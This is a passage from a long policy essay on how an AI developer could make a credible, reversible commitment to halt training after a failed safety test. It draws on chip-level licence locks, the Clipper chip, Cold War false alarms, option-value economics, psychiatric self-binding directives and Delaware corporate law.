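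| Licences enforced by firmware | Published design | Yes, unless someone tampers with the chips |
| Off-switches built into a chip's circuits | On paper | Yes |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | On paper | Yes |

Ansari rated the last of these as speculative and found no prototype. Its designers have not decided who would hold the keys or what would happen if a keyholder did not respond. Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating, but saw no technological hurdle to controls over a whole data centre, which could include switches that turn off its chips.

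Existing chips have some of the features a licence needs. Petrie thought in 2024 that the H100 probably had the necessary security, and that engineers could build a basic firmware version in about three months and a sturdier one in six. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari compares this product with a RAND proposal under which an AI chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computation.

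Controls built into the circuits will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the controls would take another 4 years to spread widely. Even if work had begun in April 2026, they would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that developers could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028.

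Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a compute limit. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry to track chips and their buyers, and laws on who may make and use the chips. They accept that some of these mechanisms, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready.

A single developer needs much less than this, because it knows where its chips are and can install the lock itself. It mainly has to stop its later managers from removing the lock, which they could hardly do on thousands of chips without many employees noticing. Ansari argues that such hardware should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, instead of making it impossible. That could be enough for a developer that would also forfeit a large deposit if anyone found tampering.

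Governments and chip companies have so far concentrated on preventing chip smuggling. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks the identity and location of chips. When NVIDIA first described its monitoring software, it said the software could only read data, not change how a chip works.

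The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also require checks on where exported chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could choose between methods such as inspections and signals from the chip. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could meet them. Being able to verify where chips are would make it harder to move training to hidden machines, although the act would not give anyone a way to halt training.

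### Copies and knowledge outside the lock

A lock on the chips doesn't affect what people have already learned or copied. An employee can take a training method to another company, and a thief who has the weights can run them on other machines. Barnett and colleagues warn that models could become impossible to control once they spread. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can make up for a limit on compute.

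Supporters of locking chips reply that knowledge is of limited use without thousands of chips to apply it. This argument is strongest for the largest models, but it may weaken as methods improve. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards.

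The developer may also own older chips that have no lock. Suppose these chips provide a fifth of its computing power. A run that would take three months on all its chips would take 15 months on these alone. Locking only the newer chips could therefore still cause a long delay, if the developer's contracts prevented it from renting more.

### Whether escrow makes systems less secure

NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any built-in switch would help hackers, and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government introduced this chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority to listen in.

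In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get round the escrow. Each call carried a data field that identified the key investigators should request. A checksum with only 65,536 possible values protected this field. A user could try false fields until one passed the check, then make an encrypted call that investigators could not decrypt with the escrowed key. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

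NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose a licensing rule, which would affect the chips it sells, but the history of the Clipper chip supports part of its argument. A small design error defeated that chip's purpose, and the possibility of government eavesdropping put buyers off. Suspicion alone can hurt a chipmaker. For example, PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access, which the company denied.

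A training licence key allows a chip to run but does not reveal what the chip is working on, so its risks differ from Clipper's. Someone who stole the key could unlock the chips, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable them permanently. Petrie would guard against theft by requiring several holders to sign and by using different keys for different batches of chips. He would guard against destruction by keeping encrypted backups in several places. He accepts that a faulty lock could stop a chip that has permission to run, and that data centres cut off from the internet may object to sending out the random numbers. Encrypted weights are more like Clipper, since anyone with both the key and the files could read them.

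NVIDIA distinguishes hidden or compulsory switches from optional features that the user controls. A lock that a developer chose to install would be neither hidden nor compulsory, but the developer would have to give up control of it afterwards for the lock to be binding.

### Who controls the holders

*Resourced Authority* observes that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has authority over the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote switches in international agreements, because many countries would refuse to give a foreign government the power to disable their chips. A developer has a similar reason to worry that a rival or a government could pressure the key holders into stopping its training without good cause.

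Designers of these schemes usually propose dividing control of the keys or licences among several parties. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, and would exclude chip manufacturers from the decision because they have their own interests. Dividing control does little good if the developer chooses friendly holders or pays all their salaries.

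Clear instructions to the key holders would make corruption easier to detect. If the holders must sign unless the testing laboratory has certified a dangerous result or missed its deadline, anyone can check a public record of their signatures against the laboratory's reports. A mismatch would be weaker evidence of corruption if the holders could use their own judgment.

### Keeping existing services running

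A switch that turns off every chip would also cut off the developer's customers. A halt to training need not affect the medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management that NVIDIA lists among the uses of its processors. But a hospital that relied on the developer's models could lose them if the same lock covered the chips that serve customers. The holders might then hesitate to let a licence lapse even when the alarm was correct.

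The simplest remedy is to put the lock only on the chips reserved for training. The developer could still try to train on the other chips, so someone has to check what those are being used for. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to fool it. Much recent training also consists of having a model attempt tasks and then adjusting its weights. During the attempts, which can take long periods, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

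Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then move to on-chip controls once those controls were reliable. Their plan would allow existing AI services to continue. Petrie suggests that later designs could issue licences for particular weights or approved tasks, so that a developer could keep serving its current model but could not use the chips to train a new one. Barnett and colleagues also list chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones efficiently, and rate them as closer to ready than other controls built into hardware. Until such chips exist, a developer would have to combine locked training chips with inspections of the rest.

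## Deciding how reversible the halt should be

A developer that has locked its training chips still has to decide how a halt can end. Making the halt harder to lift makes the promise more credible, but it also means a mistaken halt does more harm. Outsiders have little reason to believe the promise if the developer's own board can lift the halt whenever it likes, but if nobody can lift it, a faulty test could stop the company's work for good.

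The right to restart isn't enough by itself. The developer also needs its checkpoints, its staff and enough money to carry on.

### What human review prevented in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, in which an aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. During the alarm, ten fighters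 took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that officials had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. In his memo, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), he said that satellites and radars had been working normally and had detected nothing. No nuclear-armed aircraft was activated. He found it reassuring that people could override the computer's mistakes. But according to records that the National Security Archive published later, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

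On 26 September 1983, when relations were much worse, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

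In both cases people had something to check the alarm against. The Americans had other sensors, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Someone who saw only the faulty display could not have known the alarm was false. Reviewers of an AI halt would likewise need evidence besides the failed test, such as results from a different kind of test and from examining the model directly.

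Human review is not always so reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive also reports that Odom argued in 1979 against launching missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings, because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

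Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but a developer can restart a training run from its last checkpoint. The people who control nuclear weapons therefore have to check an alarm before they act on it, perhaps within minutes. A developer can halt first and spend weeks checking. If the alarm was false, the developer has lost time and money. This makes an automatic halt much easier to defend than an automatic launch, as long as the halt isn't long enough to bankrupt the developer or give a less careful rival the lead.

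### The value of waiting

Economists have a theory of how to choose when one option can't be undone. It began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and deals with choices such as whether to preserve a piece of land or build on it.

Suppose building is worth 60, while preserving the land will turn out to be worth either 20 or 90, with equal probability. Preservation is worth 55 on average, so building is the better choice if the owner must decide now. An owner who can wait until the value is known will build if it is 20 and preserve the land if it is 90, which is worth 75 on average. Waiting is therefore better than building now if the delay reduces that value by less than 15. This gain of 15 is called the option value.

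Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investments. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Fisher stressed that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

Like building on the land, training a model past a capability threshold may be impossible to undo if the model could escape human control or somebody could steal it. A halt keeps the choice open, but it has option value only if the developer uses the time to learn. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a developer might learn, using the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk in a model where safety research reduces the danger from all later AI systems. In his model, a developer that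 put all its compute into safety research would halve that danger about every 2.9 months. A six-week halt would reduce it by about 28%, or by about 15% if the research were half as productive. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

A halt also prevents some learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that people learn about a technology by scaling it up as well as by waiting. They think the six-month pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. That is fair evidence that an early halt would have had a downside, though the absence of a disaster doesn't show the risk was small.

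Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit instead, which caps how far a company can scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. Scaling more slowly preserves the option of halting later. In their model, this is the only rule that both gives the best worst-case result and is one the regulator would never later want to replace, so it avoids time inconsistency. But their regulator acts in society's interest and can enforce the limit. A developer setting its own limit would still be tempted to raise it for profit.

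### When halting is also hard to undo

The discussion so far has treated only continuing development as irreversible. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) examined the case in which a precaution also has unrecoverable costs. Irreversible damage is a reason to take the precaution early, but these costs are a reason to wait.

In his example, a $2 billion policy would end a source of pollution. In ten years, society will learn whether the damage per ton is low or high. Adopting the policy now has an expected net benefit of $500 million, but waiting is worth $87 million more because the policy may turn out to be unnecessary. If society could recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years, adopting it now would be worth $98 million more than waiting. If none of the cost were recoverable but the pollution disappeared half as fast, adopting it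 now would be worth $162 million more than waiting.

Making a halt easy to undo therefore justifies halting on weaker evidence, as well as limiting the damage from a false alarm. But being able to recover only part of the cost may not help. In Pindyck's example, society would reverse the policy only if it could recover at least 62.5% of the cost. Likewise, a developer may have the right to restart but find, after a long halt, that it has lost too much for restarting to be worthwhile.

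How long a leading developer can wait depends partly on its rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. On these assumptions, the leader would still be ahead after a three-month halt but not after an 18-month one.

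Even a halt that both countries observe becomes riskier with time. They keep acquiring chips, so either could advance faster if it decided to cheat. In Gan's example, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. This leaves each country less time to respond, and after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they are a good reason to include review dates in any long agreement.

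### Exits that cost something

An escape clause lets someone abandon a commitment but imposes a penalty for doing so. The political economist Susanne Lohmann published the best-known model of this in 1992. In it, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss him if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times dismissing him isn't worth the penalty, so the public can trust him to keep inflation low. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the penalty, so he adopts the policy it wants before it has to dismiss him. In a later article, Lohmann wrote that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility.

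An escape clause of this kind can fail if people expect the government to use it. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studied governments that promised a fixed exchange rate but could devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluing more attractive. The same exit cost can therefore produce a good result or one far worse than having no exit, depending on what people expect.

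Something similar could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it has to pay a fee of 4 to end a halt early. If rivals expect it to stay halted, they halt too, and it would gain only 3 by resuming training, so it stays halted. If they expect it to resume, they keep training, and it would lose 6 by staying halted, so it pays the fee and resumes. In each case the rivals' expectation proves correct. A higher fee, such as 7, would keep the developer halted whatever rivals expected, but it would also do so after a false alarm.

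Obstfeld adds that the penalty for leaving has to fall on the person who decides to leave. A fee charged to an AI company falls mostly on its shareholders, so an executive who owns few shares may not mind it. Cutting the executives' own pay when they end a halt early would deter them more.

An exit fee suits monetary policy better than it suits AI. The government in Lohmann's model abandons its commitment when a crisis makes doing so especially valuable, and that is usually a good reason. A large gain is not such a good reason for an AI developer because, as the forfeit example showed, the developer may gain most from a dangerous model.

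Binding oneself may also be hard to reverse, so delaying it can have option value. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, Haubrich and Ritter (1995) give an example of a policymaker that would always adopt a rule if it had to choose once and for all. If it can adopt the rule later, it waits about 30% of the time, or about 35% when conditions are slightly less predictable. An AI developer that doesn't yet trust its tests has the same reason to delay. A workable way out of the commitment weakens that reason. This matters because a developer that waits for perfect tests may by then have a model it doesn't want to stop training.

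### When review beats an automatic halt

The earlier example, in which 47% of a test's alarms are true, shows when review is worth having. Of the 170 alarms, 80 were true and 90 were false. Let *D* be the loss from continuing with a dangerous model, including harm to other people, and *H* the loss from a needless halt. Ignoring every alarm loses 80*D* and halting after every alarm loses 90*H*, so an automatic halt is better than ignoring the alarm if *D* is more than 1.125*H*.

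Now suppose reviewers cancel 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the true ones. Nine needless halts remain, and 16 dangerous models continue, so the loss is 16*D* + 9*H*. Halting after every alarm without review loses 90*H*, so review is better only if *D* is below about 5*H*.

The result depends heavily on how many true alarms the reviewers cancel, which is where pressure from the developer matters most.

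| Reviewers | True alarms cancelled | False alarms cancelled | Review beats a fully automatic halt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 50% | *D* is below 11.3*H* |
| As first assumed | 20% | 90% | *D* is below 5.1*H* |
| Under pressure | 50% | 90% | *D* is below 2.0*H* |
| Willing to cancel almost anything | 90% | 90% | *D* is below 1.1*H* |

Reviewers who cancel 90% of all alarms, true or false, are no help, because their decisions don't depend on whether the danger is real. Having them review an alarm is better than halting automatically only when ignoring the alarm would also be better. The cautious reviewers correct far fewer mistakes than those assumed at first, but they are the better choice when the danger is grave.

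Whether a halt should be fully automatic also depends on its length. On the earlier estimates, a six-week delay might cost a developer about $2 billion in idle chips and lost sales. Under the first assumptions about the reviewers, a fully automatic halt would then be better if continuing with a dangerous model caused more than about $10 billion of harm on average. If a year-long halt cost $50 billion (an invented figure), the harm would have to exceed about $250 billion. The same danger could therefore justify an automatic halt of six weeks but not one of a year.

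This calculation also assumes that review takes no time. Suppose it takes a tenth as long as a full halt. A needless halt during the review then causes a loss of 0.1*H*, and continuing with a dangerous model during the review causes a loss of 0.1*D*. Halting first adds a loss of 8.1*H* over the 81 false alarms that the reviewers cancel, but avoids a loss of 6.4*D* over the 64 true alarms that they uphold. Halting first is therefore better if *D* is more than about 1.3*H*. This is only slightly above 1.125*H*, the threshold at which an alarm is worth acting on at all, so almost any alarm that justifies a halt also justifies a short automatic halt while people check it.

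### Choosing a restart rule

The developer then has to decide how much agreement a restart requires. Suppose five reviewers judge the model independently, and each is right 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to restart | Safe models allowed to restart | Dangerous models allowed to restart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring four votes instead of three prevents most dangerous restarts, but it leaves about a quarter of safe models halted. Requiring all five would keep two thirds of safe models halted. As with the key-holders, these figures are too optimistic if one misleading test can affect all the reviewers. Requiring outside consent has a similar effect to requiring a supermajority, and is more useful when the main worry is pressure from the developer rather than honest error.

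An expiry date deals with the opposite problem. A halt without one could become permanent even though nobody chose that, because waiting another month may always seem like a small loss. But if the halt ends on a fixed date whatever happens, a developer can wait instead of making the model safer. After a weak warning sign, the halt could end on its expiry date unless the reviewers renew it, but after strong evidence of grave danger, it should continue until they vote to end it.

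Restrictions can also come in stages. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restrictions on training models, on further training finished models, and on using them. They also argue that anyone designing a halt must consider how to reverse it once safety is assured. If the first stage stops only the next training run, a false alarm does much less damage. But Gan points out that pausing development doesn't remove the danger from models already in use. If the test suggests that the current model is dangerous, the first stage has to restrict that model too.

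| Design | Error it limits | Error that remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic halt, then review | Harm during the review, and long halts after false alarms | Reviewers may release a dangerous model |
| Expiry date | A false alarm that never ends | A dangerous model restarts when the time runs out |
| Staged restrictions | Costly responses to false alarms | A real danger may need a stronger response than the first stage |
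| Supermajority or outside consent to restart | Restarting a dangerous model, especially under pressure | False alarms last longer |
| Exit that costs money | Leaving for a small gain | Leaving when a dangerous model is very profitable |

A developer could combine several of these designs. A failed test might stop training for 30 days and limit the tested model to safety work. Five outside reviewers would examine the model during that time, and training could resume only if four of them agreed. If they were still divided after 90 days, a second laboratory would have to run a different kind of test, so that one faulty result could not prolong the halt indefinitely.

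The developer should not have to explain exactly what went wrong with the first test before restarting. In June 1980, NORAD's computers produced more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers suspected a 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter that they had been unable to make it fail again.

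## When it is legitimate to bind better-informed successors

Reviewers who refuse to lift a halt may be enforcing earlier managers' promise against later managers who know more. The later managers have the model and its test results, but they are also under the most pressure to continue.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. According to a critic quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic employees compared their company's safety policy to this arrangement.

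Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the orders or the one tied to the mast. In the story the choice is easy, because Circe has described exactly what the song will do and the danger ends once the ship is out of earshot. But if Ulysses had seen a rock ahead that nobody else had noticed, the crew, with wax in their ears, could not have heard his warning, and his struggling would have looked the same as if the song had caused it.

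A manager who says that a halt is a mistake may likewise have given in to temptation or learned something important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threshold is so low that it halts safe models. Suppose also that managers who badly want to continue will call the threshold too low 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it isn't. When these managers call the threshold too low, the chance that they are right is only about 23%, compared with 20% before they spoke.

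### Elster's change of mind

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster analysed the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, a person binds himself when he decides to change something in the outside world so that he is more likely to make a particular decision later. Merely resolving to be strong doesn't count. A smoker could go for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes, or tell his friends he is giving up, so that they will mock him if he smokes. Elster thought it was usually more practical to penalise giving in than to make it impossible.

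He also came close to saying that societies should bind themselves in this way through their constitutions. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), had already written that kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard royal commands that break the law.

In that book Elster withdrew much of what he had said about constitutions. The people who write a constitution often bind others, including citizens not yet born. Part of an individual may plan for the long term, but society has "neither an ego nor an id", so no group in it has a special claim to speak for everyone's lasting interests. Elster also doubted that constitutions could bind a society, since little outside the society can enforce its commitments.

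Courts, key-holders, compute suppliers and other outsiders can hold an AI company to its commitments, but Elster's objection about binding other people still applies. A chief executive who restricts her own choices next year is binding herself, as Ulysses did. If she restricts whoever has her job in 2032, she is binding someone else, much as a person writing a constitution does.

The earlier decision is also not always the calmer one. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that people commit themselves coolly to prevent heated decisions later. An AI developer might instead promise a halt because an accident has alarmed it, or to win favour with a government about to regulate it. Its later managers could then think more clearly than those who made the promise.

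### Patients who ask others to overrule them

Psychiatry has the most developed practice of holding people to their earlier choices. Some people with bipolar disorder refuse treatment during an episode of mania or depression and regret it afterwards. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a patient asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they object at the time.

The patient and a member of the treatment team sign the directive, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. It can cover hospital admission, medication and ways of calming a crisis, and the patient cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, but German law does not.

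The main safeguard is an assessment of capacity, the ability to make a particular decision. In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen propose a model in which doctors could enforce a directive only after an assessment found that the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. The directive would help with the assessment, for instance by describing how the patient thinks when ill. Refusing treatment would not be enough to show incapacity, since English law does not treat an unwise decision as proof of it.

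Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report the first large study of what patients think of self-binding. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder whose answers the researchers used, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 90 (10%) thought it was not, and 120 (13%) were undecided. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of the 932. The table shows what share of each group mentioned each reason, and many people mentioned several.

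| Reason mentioned | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Overruling me would violate my rights or dignity | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Practical problems in writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Many of the practical worries were about directives going out of date. Compulsory treatment did not seem to turn people against the idea, since 36% of those in favour had been detained in hospital, compared with 25% of those against.

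The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also asked about the idea in general, so it can't show how people feel after doctors have enforced a directive against them.

One objection is that doctors might overrule someone who is still able to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that the contracts are usually meant to apply while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Gergel and Owen's model avoids this, but doctors who wait until a patient has clearly lost capacity may act too late to prevent the harm.

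A patient's values may also change. One respondent described being happy and productive when manic, and did not want doctors to prevent it. If such a person can still reason about treatment, a capacity assessment gives doctors no grounds for preferring the earlier wishes. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment, although it supports planning ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want others to overrule them. That is a good argument for offering directives to patients who want them, but not for imposing them on anyone else.

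AI developers lack much of what makes these directives defensible. Many patients have been through earlier episodes and know what to expect, while a board promising a halt may never have been through one. Managers who want to continue are not ill, and no doctor can certify that they have lost the capacity to decide. A better model is the rule that a judge who owns shares in a company must not hear its case, which applies even if nobody proves that the shares would sway the judge. Similarly, a developer can take the decision to restart away from people who would profit from restarting, without accusing them of bad judgment.

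### Whether one generation may bind the next

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against binding successors in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not deplete it, and he argued that a generation could bind only itself. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

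Senior managers turn over faster than generations do. If a fifth of those remaining left each year, half would be gone in just over three years. On Jefferson's principle, a promise to halt should lapse at that point unless the new managers renew it.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, argues that a constitution that restricts later choices can be compatible with the consent of the governed, because inherited rules can make it easier for people to govern themselves. Grammar restricts how speakers use words, but without it they could hardly say anything. Likewise, citizens who had to agree afresh on how to vote and who should count the votes would find it hard to decide anything else.

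This defence works better for procedures than for decisions that people reasonably disagree about. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts a drinker who gives a friend his car keys with a woman who has long wavered between religious views. She settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later her doubts return and she asks for the key back. The friend can't treat her like the drinker, because she is still thinking about a hard question.

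A promise to halt usually includes both procedures and a disputed judgment about which test score should trigger the halt. Rules about who runs the test, when they publish the result and who reviews it help later managers make sound decisions, so there is a good case for making them last. The trigger score is an estimate by people who had seen only weaker models. A developer could therefore protect the procedures for ten years but have outside reviewers set the score again every two years.

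### What Delaware law allows a board to promise

Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of that state's corporation law gives the board of directors the power to manage the company, unless the law or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Changing the charter normally takes a vote of both the board and the shareholders.

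The leading cases are about "poison pills", which let existing shareholders buy new shares at half price if a hostile bidder acquires too large a stake. This makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels the pill. A bidder can get round it by persuading shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel it. In 1997 the housebuilder Toll Brothers adopted a "dead hand" pill, which only its current directors, or successors they approved, could cancel during the next ten years.

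The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (1998) that a shareholder could challenge the pill. If the facts were as he alleged, the pill unlawfully gave some directors powers that others lacked and deprived a future board of its power to manage the company. The judge did not finally decide whether the pill was invalid, because the company had only asked him to dismiss the case.

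Later that year the software company Mentor Graphics tried to buy Quickturn, a maker of tools for testing chip designs. Quickturn's board adopted a milder rule that made newly elected directors wait six months before cancelling its pill to help whoever had backed their election. The board said it wanted the new directors to take time to learn what the company was worth. Delaware's Supreme Court still struck the rule down. Justice Holland (1998), in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, wrote that any such limit on a board's authority had to be in the charter.

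A court would probably also reject a resolution by an AI developer's board that no later board could lift a halt for six months. Quickturn's rule was likewise meant to make new directors stop and think, and the court rejected it even though it was temporary and covered only one kind of decision. The court did stress that selling the company was fundamentally important to shareholders, but training the next model is also fundamentally important to an AI developer's shareholders.

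Boards can still sign ordinary contracts that limit what their successors may do. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) cited an exclusive supply contract and a loan that penalises the company for paying dividends. He distinguished these from agreements about who governs the company. The investment bank Moelis had agreed to get its founder's written consent before taking 18 kinds of action, and Laster held that this left the board unable to manage the company. In another 2024 case, *Wagner v. BRP Group*, the Delaware Court of Chancery said a prior-approval requirement might be valid in a commercial contract but was invalid in a governance agreement. A clause that suspends training on rented chips looks commercial, but one that gives a trustee a general veto over the board's decisions does not.

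Delaware's legislature responded in 2024 with section 122(18), which lets companies make governance agreements with their shareholders. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, these agreements can include only terms that the charter could lawfully contain. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the shareholder had sued too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The court did not decide whether the terms had been lawful when Moelis agreed to them.

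The delay mattered because the terms were voidable, so they stood unless someone challenged them in time. Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed* explains that they were voidable rather than void because Moelis could have achieved the same thing by amending its charter. A halt promise with a similar flaw might therefore survive if nobody challenged it promptly. Delaware's courts are still working out the consequences. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision of more than 100 pages on the subject.

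| Form of the halt promise | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy or board resolution | The next board | A term forbidding the next board to repeal it is probably invalid |
| Commercial contract, such as a compute lease | The parties together | The developer may prefer to break it and pay damages |
| Governance agreement with a shareholder | The parties together | Invalid if the charter could not contain the same term |
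| Charter provision | The board and shareholders together | They may remove it once a halt becomes expensive |

Directors may even have a duty to break a valid contract. In a 2017 case described by Arnold & Porter (2018), a Delaware court allowed a claim to proceed that directors should have committed an "efficient breach" of an obligation to buy back shares, because honoring it harmed the company's other shareholders. If continuing to train were worth $3 billion a month and damages for breach came to $1 billion, shareholders could make a similar argument against a halt. The argument would be weaker at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must also consider the people its conduct affects.

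A halt meant to outlast the current board is most secure as a charter provision. Delaware law allows such a provision to depend on an outside event or another body's decision, so the trigger could be a testing laboratory's certificate. But the charter must state what happens when the trigger occurs. In 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a charter did not incorporate a separate agreement by saying only that some of the charter's provisions were "subject to" that agreement.

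Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose is broad enough to justify either halting or continuing. If Anthropic added a specific halt clause, ordinarily neither the founders nor the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could remove it alone. The exception would be if the founders and employees together overruled the Trust.

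### Five tests for a halt promise

**Did the people who made the promise foresee the later pressure?** Ulysses and the patients could describe in advance what would affect their judgment. A developer can do the same by writing down that it expects the model that triggers the halt to be very profitable and its rivals to be close behind. If later managers cite profit or competition as reasons to restart, those are the reasons the promise was meant to withstand. An unforeseen reason, such as a government's request for help against an attack already under way, should be considered afresh.

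**Can new evidence change the outcome?** The wax in the ears of Odysseus's crew blocked warnings as well as temptation. A promise to halt should let evidence about the danger reach people who can act on it, without giving them a stake in the profits.

Binding managers is easier to justify when the danger to others is grave. A halt costs shareholders and employees money and may deprive patients of a new medicine, but continuing with a dangerous model could kill people who have no connection with the company. Jefferson defended the right of the living to manage their own affairs, and a decision that puts outsiders' lives at risk is not just the managers' own affair.

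A halt promise is easier to justify if the people it binds agreed to it. Unlike people born under a constitution, managers can read the promise before taking the job, and investors can read it before buying shares. Existing shareholders can vote on it. The public has usually not agreed to either the halt or the training, so its lack of consent does not favour either.

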